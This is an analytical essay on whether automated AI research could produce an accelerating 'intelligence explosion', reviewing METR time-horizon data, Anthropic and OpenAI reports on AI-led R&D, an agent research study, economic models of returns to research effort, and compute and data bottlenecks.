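Completed tasks are better evidence than the number of lines of code written. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, compares models by their *time horizon*, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Understanding AI describes how METR hired programmers and timed them. They took about eight hours to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by writing code for graphics chips. GPT-2, an early language model, could do tasks that took people about two seconds, while GPT-5 could do tasks that took them around three hours, about 5,400 times as long.

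The horizon has doubled about every 129 days since 2023, according to METR data up to April 2026 charted by the website Globaia. At that rate, a three-hour horizon would grow sevenfold in a year, to about 21 hours.

METR's tasks are now too short to measure the best models well. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon as "at least" 16 hours, near the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails. If the model passes most of the longest tasks, METR learns only that its horizon is longer than those tasks, and may be unable to tell 20 hours from 200. Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive to prepare because skilled people have to spend days on each one.

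A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a human 16 hours. The model may need much less time, though Anthropic writes that Mythos Preview could "work for" that long. A model completes tasks at the limit of its horizon only half the time, so it has a one-in-eight chance of completing a project of three independent tasks of that length unaided. It may still be very useful if a person can quickly see which attempts failed and have the model try again.

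Rapid progress on tasks with clear goals has made some sceptics' claims outdated. In 2025 Transformer reported that models did better than human experts for the first two hours on RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering problems, but then fell behind. Ege Erdil, co-founder of Mechanize, told Transformer that AI was "very far" from doing even fairly simple software engineering on its own. Anthropic describes similarly rapid progress on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models reproduced the results of about 20 per cent of the papers in 2024 and had practically mastered the test fifteen months later.

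Agents have since beaten human experts at training small language models quickly, and at using weaker models to train stronger ones. In these experiments, a computer can score each attempt, so the agent can try hundreds of changes and keep the ones that help. Researchers often have no such score. They have to choose the question, decide what evidence would answer it, and notice when an approach is not worth continuing.

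### What the AI companies report

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own research and development Claude does. It uses Epoch AI's scale, on which level 0 means no AI involvement. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* give the results for August:

| Level | What AI does | Share of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3 | Less than large portions of the task | Under 10% |
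| 3, "collaborates" | Large portions, under close human direction | More than 64% |
| 4, "leads" | Most of the task, from a general instruction, while a human supervises | 26% |
| 5 | Everything, from finding the problem to putting the solution into use | None measured |

In February Claude had led less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's research and development. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called the company's report the clearest sign yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models.

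The rise is impressive, but it may overstate how much Claude improved, because the index counts Claude as leading a task once it can do most of it from a general instruction. Suppose Claude could do 45 per cent of each task of a certain kind on its own in February and 55 per cent in August. The index would count none of these tasks as led by Claude in February and all of them in August, although Claude's share of each had grown by only ten percentage points.

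Anthropic used its own models to rate its work from internal records such as Slack messages. The models can rate far more work than people could read, but they might misidentify who had the decisive idea in a conversation, and outsiders can't check the records. Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators.

Surveying staff doesn't solve the problem either. In its review of what Anthropic's February 2026 risk report said about automated research, METR (2026) judged that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were not detailed enough. Earlier METR research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which took Anthropic's planned corrections into account, repeated the criticism about calibration.

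OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision.

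OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, these figures measure how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent might spend a day on something that a person would finish in an hour, or the other way round.

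The results of those tasks are more informative. OpenAI says its agents' success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. This fits OpenAI's definition of an intern, who works under direction, but falls well short of a researcher who works alone.

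OpenAI used an AI system to decide whether each task had succeeded and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Whether original research has succeeded is often unclear for some time, so the remaining tasks probably include too much engineering and too little research. The models also still fail at some engineering. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

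OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. High-level planning also accounts for only a tiny share of the text that its agents produce, though this alone would prove little, since a decision to abandon a project may take one sentence.

### Two papers that the experts rejected

Outsiders have sometimes tested AI's ability to do original research by submitting its papers to conferences. An automated system called AI Scientist-v2 produced three papers for a conference workshop, and one scored well enough for acceptance. That was a real achievement, but conference reviewing is inconsistent. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, twice had two committees review the same papers and found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a repeat of the process. AI papers are also cheap to produce. If each has a 5 per cent chance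 of acceptance, a developer who submits twenty has a 64 per cent chance of at least one acceptance to announce.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet published, so the agents couldn't have seen the answers. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' work as conference reviewers would. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how a model that makes predictions from tables of data could detect that the data had changed.

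Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 worth of AI use, further credit for experiments, and full access to a computer and the web. The agents did all the engineering without human help, apart from one software fault that Kirgis and colleagues had to repair. They surveyed the literature, fixed problems with rented computers and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven team members who gave a prediction had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

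The research was poor. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas scored 2, "Reject", and the other scored 1, "Strong Reject". The agents' initial ideas were sensible and resembled the ones the human authors had started with, but the agents dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. The other agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within fourteen hours. It had 110 hours left, but it stopped looking and wrote a paper arguing that no such method would work. One of the human experts compared its reasoning to "proof by example".

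The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human experts later found. In about fifteen rounds of review, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they never started over, and both left more than half of their AI budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make the papers look better.

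Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running it in OpenAI's own software in case the first setup had held the agents back. Sol improved on the earlier agents by using real data, but otherwise failed in much the same way. It used up its budget in just over two days, with nearly a hundred hours remaining, whereas the earlier agents had left budget unspent.

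This is the best independent evidence on whether AI can do open-ended AI research, but it covers only two questions. The graders knew that the papers came from AI, had their own favoured answers, and were also co-authors of the study. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for thinking that runaway superintelligence is unlikely to come soon, and they have published the reviews so that readers can judge them. The study also had no human comparison. The original authors had worked for months, and a good researcher given six days might not write an acceptable paper either, but would probably not stop early with most of the budget unspent, as the AI did.

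The study doesn't cover the strongest models. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's best model, Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited what it could do in advanced AI research. Extra reasoning had already made Opus 4.8 better at writing and at reviewing the literature, but it didn't fix the main faults.

### How much judgement is needed

The companies do have some evidence that AI's judgement is improving. According to a summary of its figures on the news site gentic.news, Anthropic compared the next steps researchers chose during their work with those its best model proposed. The model's choice was better 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026.

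This is compatible with the failures that Kirgis and colleagues observed. Their agents also made reasonable small corrections, such as rerunning an experiment or checking a suspicious statistic, but they didn't recognise that the whole project was failing. A researcher who chooses the next step has usually already chosen the problem and the approach, so a model could win most of these comparisons and still be unable to run a project.

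The AI reviewers might eventually help developers train better agents. If a program could reliably tell good research from bad, developers could train agents to produce work it rates highly, much as they train them on mathematics and code. But the agents wrote only bad papers, so nobody knows whether the reviewers would recognise a good one or reject everything.

Agents with today's weaknesses could do most AI research if progress comes mainly from thousands of small improvements that a computer can score. If progress comes instead from a few ideas whose value is hard to see at first, people would still have to find and recognise those ideas. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is of each kind.

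AI progress could speed up before AI can do all the work of AI researchers. METR criticised Anthropic's risk report for overlooking this possibility. Between August and October 2026, METR examined Anthropic using internal data, test scores for unreleased models, and interviews with staff. According to Globaia, METR found roughly double the pace of progress on well-specified tasks, where AI was already strongest.

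## Whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder

A larger AI workforce makes discoveries faster, so it also uses up the easy ones faster. AI progress can keep accelerating itself only if research effort grows fast enough to outweigh the rising difficulty. Chalmers addressed this with his proportionality thesis, which Winfield denied, but neither had data. Other sceptics have argued the point in more detail, and economists have reduced much of the question to a single number.

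### The case for rising difficulty

Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, published two blog posts in 2014, *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears* and *Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye*. He argued that a mind of intelligence 2 is probably more than twice as hard to design as a mind of intelligence 1. He compared this to computational chemistry, where some accurate methods need about 128 times as much computation when the molecule doubles in size. With such a method, a computer that is a thousand times faster can simulate a molecule only about 2.7 times as large in the same time.

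How fast a machine's intelligence grows depends on how quickly improvements get harder. Suppose reaching intelligence *I* takes *I*² units of work in total, and a machine of intelligence *I* does *I* units of work a month. A machine twice as intelligent works twice as fast, but each further gain takes twice as much work, so growth is only linear, as in Bostrom's formula when recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence. If the total work rises with the cube of intelligence instead, the monthly gains shrink.

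But the calculation also assumes that a machine twice as intelligent does only twice as much work. If it did eight times as much, perhaps because it thought of methods that the less intelligent one would have missed, progress would accelerate even though the difficulty rose with the square of intelligence. The outcome therefore depends on whether difficulty grows faster than the ability to overcome it, and Naam's argument is mainly about the growth of difficulty.

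Naam also argued that large companies are already a kind of superintelligence. Intel used thousands of engineers and a huge amount of computing power to design better processors, yet it hadn't become far more capable than the rest of the world. The usual answer is that a better processor didn't give Intel more engineers, whereas more efficient software lets an AI company run more AI researchers.

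In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that accelerating growth sustained over many generations of machines is an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly good evidence. One of his reasons for doubt is that exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear gains in performance in chess, Go and weather forecasting. If intelligence behaves the same way, machines could multiply their resources repeatedly and improve only at a steady rate.

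But whether a gain counts as linear depends on the scale. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much as the opponent, and a player 800 points ahead should score about a hundred times as much. A linear rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the ratio of the scores. This doesn't refute Thorstad, because nobody knows which scale is right for research. But the shape of the curve can't settle the matter without a measurement of how much a gain in performance helps the next round of research.

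In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, described science as a system that has been improving itself for centuries, because it produces better instruments and methods, which scientists use to make further discoveries. The number of scientists has grown exponentially, but in his view the rate of important discoveries has stayed roughly constant, because each field gets harder as it matures and larger numbers of researchers are harder to coordinate.

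This is good evidence that research gets harder as it advances, but weaker evidence about AI. The number of scientists grew mainly because of larger populations, more education and more money. A better microscope helps a biologist but doesn't create another one. If AI systems did the research, their discoveries would also enlarge the research workforce.

Chollet also argued that intelligence depends on its surroundings. A human brain achieves little without a body, an upbringing and the accumulated knowledge of a civilisation, so he expected that improving the brain alone would not help much. But AI systems already have much of civilisation's written knowledge, and they can work in large groups. His argument is stronger for subjects in which researchers have to wait for real-world results.

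In *I Still Don't Get Foom* (2014), a reply to Bostrom's book, Robin Hanson objected to treating intelligence as one quantity that a single project could quickly raise. ("Foom" is slang for a sudden takeoff.) He argued that intelligence is a name for many separate skills and a great deal of knowledge, which usually improve through many small innovations made in many places. A single project could therefore leave the rest of the world behind only by out-innovating it.

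That is a strong objection to the idea of a single machine taking over from a basement, but a weaker one to the idea that AI progress as a whole would accelerate, since millions of AI researchers could produce many small innovations and several companies could employ them at once. Hanson himself has long argued that machines able to do human work could make the economy grow far faster. If his view of intelligence is right, the acceleration would still be slower than if it depended on one great insight, because thousands of separate improvements take more work.

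### What the history of computer chips shows

The best-known measurements of rising difficulty come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb. They found that doubling the density of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They also found rising difficulty in farming and medicine. Sceptics often cite the paper as evidence against an intelligence explosion.

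Chip density doubled about twenty times over those four decades, while research effort grew 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. Density therefore doubled nearly five times for each doubling of research effort. Ideas became much harder to find, but if the chips had been doing the research, each doubling of density would have supplied far more additional effort than the next one required.

The comparison makes the loop look somewhat stronger than it would be. As Chan and colleagues note, the economists measured research by spending, which buys equipment as well as people, while a loop that runs on software alone would add only labour. The same ratio for labour alone would be lower. Even so, the example of chips shows that rising difficulty doesn't rule out an explosion. The outcome depends on how fast the difficulty rises compared with the supply of researchers.

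### A model with two exponents

The economist Charles Jones published a model in 1995 that separates these effects. For AI research it takes this form:

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* · *L*^*λ* · *A*^(1−*β*)

Here *A* is the efficiency of AI software, *L* is the amount of research labour, and *δ* is a constant for how productive the researchers are. If *A* doubles, the same chips can do twice as much.

The exponent *λ* (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If it is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If it is 0.7, doubling the number makes progress only about 1.6 times as fast, because some researchers work on the same ideas or wait for one another. The exponent *β* (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. When *β* is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as long as the last, so if one takes six months, the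 next two take twelve and twenty-four.

With human researchers, *L* comes from outside. Ord shows what changes when AI systems do all the research. The amount of labour is then the computing power used for research, *C*, multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so *L* = *C* × *A*. (Solomonoff and Moravec made the same substitution much earlier, for AI systems that design faster chips.) Putting this into Jones's equation gives

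d*A*/d*t* = *δ* · *C*^*λ* · *A*^(1+*λ*−*β*)

and dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

(d*A*/d*t*)/*A* = *δ* · *C*^*λ* · *A*^(*λ*−*β*)

With computing power fixed, only the last factor can change. If *λ* is larger than *β*, the growth rate rises as the software improves, and if *λ* is smaller, it falls. The ratio of the two is the *returns to research effort*, *r* = *λ*/*β*, and progress accelerates when *r* is above 1. (Ord uses the letter *r* for the whole exponent, 1 + *λ* − *β*. His number passes 1 at the same point, but its other values differ.)

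The same equation implies that each doubling takes 2^(*β*−*λ*) times as long as the one before. The first doubling takes six months in every case in the table.

| | *r* | First five doublings, in months | Time to become 1,000 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| *λ* = 0.7, *β* = 1 | 0.7 | 6, 7.4, 9.1, 11.2, 13.8 | About 15 years |
| *λ* = *β* | 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5 years |
| *λ* = 1, *β* = 1/1.4 | 1.4 | 6, 4.9, 4.0, 3.3, 2.7 | About 2.4 years |

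In the first row, progress slows only gradually. A fixed number of human researchers facing the same *β* would need about 500 years for the same thousandfold gain. So even when *r* is below 1, automated research could change AI enormously within a couple of decades.

In the last row, all the doublings together would take less than three years, however many there were, so the equation must stop describing reality before then. Chan and colleagues say *r* has to fall below 1 eventually, because computation has physical limits, but nobody knows how much improvement is possible before that happens.

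The substitution *L* = *C* × *A* is simplest when better software only reduces the computing power needed to run each AI researcher. It is harder to justify when better software produces more capable AI. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers then rises in the same proportion, and they call this assumption potentially questionable. It could be too cautious, because a very large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. If so, a gain in capability would add more effective researchers than the model assumes.

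### Estimates of *r*

Researchers can't observe *λ* and *β* directly, but they can estimate their ratio, *r*, from historical data. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, additional research speeds up discovery just enough to offset the rising difficulty, so *r* equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. For example, *r* is 1 if both triple every year, and about 1.6 if efficiency triples while effort doubles.

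In *Estimating idea production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) applied statistical methods to computer chess and got a value of 0.83. In Forethought's report *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson compared how fast efficiency doubled in several areas of software with how fast research inputs grew, and got a range of 1 to 4. They conclude that software progress alone could plausibly keep accelerating once AI can do all the research.

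A second report, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, uses a central value of 1.2 based on computer vision. It attributes half of recent AI progress to software and half to more computing power, then simulates only software progress, with computing power held constant.

Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, studied three areas of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. They measured research labour by the number of different people who had published papers in each area. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares these estimates with a new one based mainly on the cost of running AI:

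| Source | Evidence | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Forethought | Several areas of software | None given | 1–4 |
| Forethought | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running AI | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

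In Ho and Whitfill's third area, the range is 0.38 to 2.71. Most of the central values are above 1, which is evidence against the sceptics' claim that rising difficulty alone would stop an acceleration. But most of the ranges include values above and below 1, so the evidence is compatible with progress that fades.

Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's estimates in their illustration, in which progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months. Averaged over the three areas, *λ* is 1.40 and *β* is 1.01, and the difference of 0.39 determines how quickly the doubling times shorten.

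The average of 1.40 for *λ* is oddly high. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. Ord and Tadepalli both cap *λ* at 1, because researchers get in one another's way. The figure may reflect noise in the data or research that the count of authors missed. With the same *r*, the forecast tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months if *λ* is 1 and about 32 months if it is 0.7. These times are still short, so the conclusion holds, but *r* alone doesn't determine how fast an explosion would be.

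### Why the estimates may be wrong

The largest worry is that all this software progress happened while AI companies were rapidly adding chips. Some improvements work well only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains when developers train with a lot of computing power than when they use little. Crediting the whole gain to researchers makes the estimate of *r* too high for a world in which the supply of chips stays fixed.

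Gundlach and colleagues tested this by retraining older designs with and without particular innovations. They could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, according to Tadepalli. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of about 2,700. The other changes contributed a factor of about 2.6, or only 9 per cent a year. Tadepalli puts the growth of research labour at about 2.4-fold a year, a continuous growth rate of 0.86. The scale-independent gain alone would give an *r* of about 0.1.

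This is probably too pessimistic as a forecast. The companies already own very large numbers of chips, so they would keep the benefits of their current scale and might find further improvements that work at that scale. But the example shows how much depends on what an estimate counts as software progress. The economists in Cunningham and colleagues' paper cite estimates of 3-fold to 10-fold a year for recent years. If research effort triples annually, these imply values of *r* from 1 to 2.1.

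Other errors would make the published values too low. Most studies measure how efficiently developers train the basic model and leave out later training and the software that lets a model use tools, both of which have improved greatly. Researchers might also get around a shortage of chips with experiments that need less computing power. Leaving a neighbouring field out of the count of researchers distorts *r* only if that field grew at a different rate from the one studied.

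Another problem is that an intelligence explosion lies far outside the equation's usual range. Economists have checked such models against growth of a few per cent a year, but an explosion would involve rates many times higher and far more research labour than anyone has ever employed. Ho and Whitfill think the existing debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and they call for experiments. Cunningham's group suggest an experiment in which an AI company gives its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and measures each team's progress. Because this would be expensive, they also propose asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

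### A test of today's systems

The threshold of 1 for *r* applies to a world in which AI does all the research. For late 2026, Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is already strong enough while people still do part of the work. They multiply three quantities, and progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is above 1:

- how much efficiency rises when research effort rises
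- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when efficiency rises

For the first, they use a value of 1, because efficiency and the main research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. This value is the same ratio of growth rates as *r*, except that its inputs include computing power for experiments as well as people.

The third comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into one score. The score rises by about 4.5 points each time the computing power used for training doubles. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling software efficiency has the same effect. This is the pattern Thorstad described, in which resources multiply while performance rises in a straight line.

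Such a pattern is no obstacle if each point raises research productivity enough. If the first quantity is 1, doubling efficiency has to double research effort, so a gain of 4.5 points must be enough to double it, or about 15 per cent more research productivity per point. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if replacing the older model with the newer one made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

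Nobody has measured this directly, so the economists make a rough estimate from the recent past. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with Claude Code. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, well below the threshold of 15 per cent. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

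Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain over 16 points would be only about 4 per cent per point. Research also needs computing power as well as labour, so making the staff four times as productive raises research output less than fourfold.

The estimate is an average over more than a year, and the value of a point seems to be rising. The move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2, neither of which was much use in a laboratory. The most recent points may therefore be worth more than 9 per cent, and the economists don't rule out the value passing the threshold soon.

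### How *r* can exceed 1 while the test fails

The two results are compatible because they describe different stages of automation. When AI does all the research, doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the research workforce. Today, on the generous estimate of 9 per cent a point, the same doubling raises research effort by only about half, because people still do part of the work and better software doesn't increase their number.

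Suppose *r* is 1.4. After full automation, the strength of the feedback would be 1.4 and progress would accelerate. At present only about 56 per cent of each proportional gain in efficiency returns as research effort, so the strength is 0.56 × 1.4, or about 0.8, and the loop can't sustain itself. The strength would pass 1 if AI took over enough of the work, even if new ideas stayed just as hard to find.

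Cunningham's threshold of 15 per cent a point assumes a return of 1 on research effort, and a higher return lowers it. At a return of 1.2, the threshold is about 13 per cent. At 1.9, Ho and Whitfill's value for language models, it is about 8 per cent, slightly less than the estimated 9. This doesn't prove that the acceleration has begun, because the researchers measured their inputs differently and the 9 per cent is probably too high. But the shortfall isn't a safe margin, since plausible values for the same quantities put today's systems on either side of the threshold.

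Another possibility is that AI finds the easy improvements and then stops. Cunningham and a colleague, Manish Shetty, compare AI research to picking apples from a tree, where AI can reach only up to a certain height. It clears the lower branches very quickly. After that, progress depends on how fast its reach grows, and adding more pickers with the same reach doesn't help.

### Cheaper researchers and better researchers

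Jones's equation doesn't account for reach, because it adds all research labour together. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which is hard to believe.

Tadepalli's model therefore divides research into many tasks, all of which contribute to the result, and separates two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of the tasks that AI can do. *Efficiency* is how much work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. A better result on a task that AI could already do counts as a gain in efficiency. An explosion needs both to improve quickly.

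If AI can do only 90 days' worth of a project that takes people 100 days, the project will always take at least ten days, however efficient the AI becomes. If AI learns to do the remaining tasks but never needs less computing power to run, a company with enough chips for a thousand AI researchers will still have only a thousand. It will have to spread them over more tasks, while the next discovery requires more work than the last.

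Each kind of progress has its own version of *r*, and both have to be above 1. Tadepalli's value for efficiency is 1.07, found by dividing the growth rate of efficiency, 0.92 a year, by that of research labour, 0.86. At that value, each doubling of all the research done so far makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, which is more than the factor of 2 needed to keep up.

Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks and which of them AI can do. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizons, assuming that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. The spread of task lengths comes from 96 tasks that METR timed people doing. On that basis, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. Some of the growth in horizons came from additional chips, so Tadepalli attributes 46 per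 cent of the growth to software. The resulting value is 3.45, far above the threshold.

That figure is more doubtful than the other. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested failed because they judged their own projects badly. If the tasks that humans still do are the ones that require judgement, agents with a longer time horizon on well-defined tasks may automate much less than 60 per cent of them.

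Because the inputs are uncertain, Tadepalli ran the calculation 200,000 times with values drawn from the ranges in the literature. Efficiency passed its threshold in 56 per cent of the runs, capability in 85 per cent, and both in 49 per cent. Tadepalli warns that the 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on how the ranges were chosen and on a model that leaves a lot out.

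The simulation is more useful for showing which input contributes most to the uncertainty. Efficiency had the lower value in 80 per cent of the runs. Learning its true growth rate would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24 per cent for all the other inputs together. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency growth, but in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

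Tadepalli's result and Cunningham's also concern different times. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is strong enough now. Tadepalli asks whether it would eventually become strong enough if recent trends continued and the share of work that only people can do kept shrinking. The feedback could be too weak now and still become strong enough later.

Tadepalli's model doesn't cover what would happen after full automation, because AI in the model never does quite all of the research. The model also treats an AI with better research judgement than any human as merely an efficient one, although such an AI might find ideas that no number of ordinary researchers would. These omissions could make an explosion look less likely than it is. The other large omission could make it look more likely, because the model includes the computing power that runs AI researchers but not the computing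 power they need for their experiments.

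## Whether computing power, data and time would hold the process back

Besides researchers, AI research needs computing power for experiments, data for training, and time for long training runs to finish. A larger AI workforce supplies none of these directly. AI may also remain unable to do some research tasks. Any of these could become a bottleneck, an input or task that limits the whole process however much the others improve.

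If AI can do only 90 per cent of a 100-day project, the other ten days of work remain, so the project can go at most ten times as fast. If AI does its share a hundred times as fast, the project takes 10.9 days, and making the AI even faster would save less than a day. For the whole project to go a hundred times as fast, AI would have to do at least 99 per cent of the work.

Even a tenfold speed-up would fit ten years of progress into one. The calculation also assumes that nothing can make up for the slow part, but researchers who are short of computing power may learn as much from fewer, better-chosen experiments. In economics, the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. The table shows how much research gets done if computing power stays fixed while labour grows, assuming that both matter equally at the start.

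| Research labour | Research effort if σ = 0.5 | If σ = 1 | If σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 |

Adding researchers can increase research effort only up to a limit if σ is below 1, but without limit if σ is above 1.

### Computing power for experiments

Researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether an idea improves it. Epoch AI, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, estimates that experiments took about 90 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and final training runs only 10 per cent. If a company had a thousand times as many researchers but the same chips, each researcher would have a thousandth of the computing power for tests.

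Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from what AI companies buy. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing power, and companies respond by using 2 per cent more computing power per employee, σ is 2. Whitfill and Wu collected data on wages, staff numbers, chip prices and training runs for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

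They fitted two models to these data. One treats computing power as a quantity of calculation and gives a σ of 2.58. The other counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its leading AI model and gives a σ of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

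The models disagree because calculation became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. The price of computing power fell steeply relative to wages, and companies bought much more of it per employee, as one would expect if computing power can replace labour. But their leading AI models grew so fast that the cost of one full-size experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing power, as one would expect if they couldn't do without those experiments.

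If σ is 2.58, computing power is no obstacle in the long run, and an explosion depends on whether *r*, the returns to research effort, is above 1. If σ is close to zero and the supply of chips is fixed, an explosion requires each advance to make later ones easier to find. If advances did that, a fixed number of human researchers could produce an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

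More efficient training lets a company build a better AI model with the same chips, but testing ideas at the scale of that model takes as many chips as before, so the limit in their second model remains.

The evidence for both estimates is weak. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power, so they took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumes that the number of full-size experiments never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Epoch's figures for the same company and year imply that OpenAI spent nine times as much on research computing power as on training, though the two sources may classify training runs differently. The first estimate falls to 0.89, below the threshold, if chip prices are calculated another way. Whitfill and Wu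 also co-wrote the later paper with Cunningham, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive.

The most important factor is how small an experiment can be and still predict what will work at full size. If a test at a thousandth of the size is good enough, a company can run a thousand of them with the computing power one full-size test would need. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers already extrapolate from very small experiments, and think more research could plausibly improve the method. But a fixed thousandfold advantage is a one-time gain, so AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small tests to keep up with an exploding workforce.

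Some past innovations worked well only at large scale, which is evidence that small tests can mislead. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a company has 10 units of computing power for training, and better algorithms help only up to that level. Improving the algorithms from level 1 to level 10 makes the company's AI ten times as capable, but improving them from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until the company buys more chips.

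The same economists reply that companies expected to have more chips every year, so they had little reason to look for algorithms that make the best use of a fixed number. They argue that if the supply stopped growing, researchers would look for different improvements, as university laboratories with few chips already do to some extent. This is plausible, but nobody knows how much improvement there is to find.

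Companies could help settle the question by publishing how they divide computing power among different kinds of experiment, and how the division changes. Cunningham's group propose an experiment with randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. Companies could run it by varying the amount of AI labour, which would cost less than reassigning people. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The share must have been below 1 per cent at the start, but OpenAI wouldn't have increased it so fast if it thought computing power was too valuable to use on AI researchers.

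### Data

Language models learned mainly from text on the internet and from demonstrations by human experts. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Human demonstrations may also become less useful, because people will struggle to show a model how to do something better than any person can.

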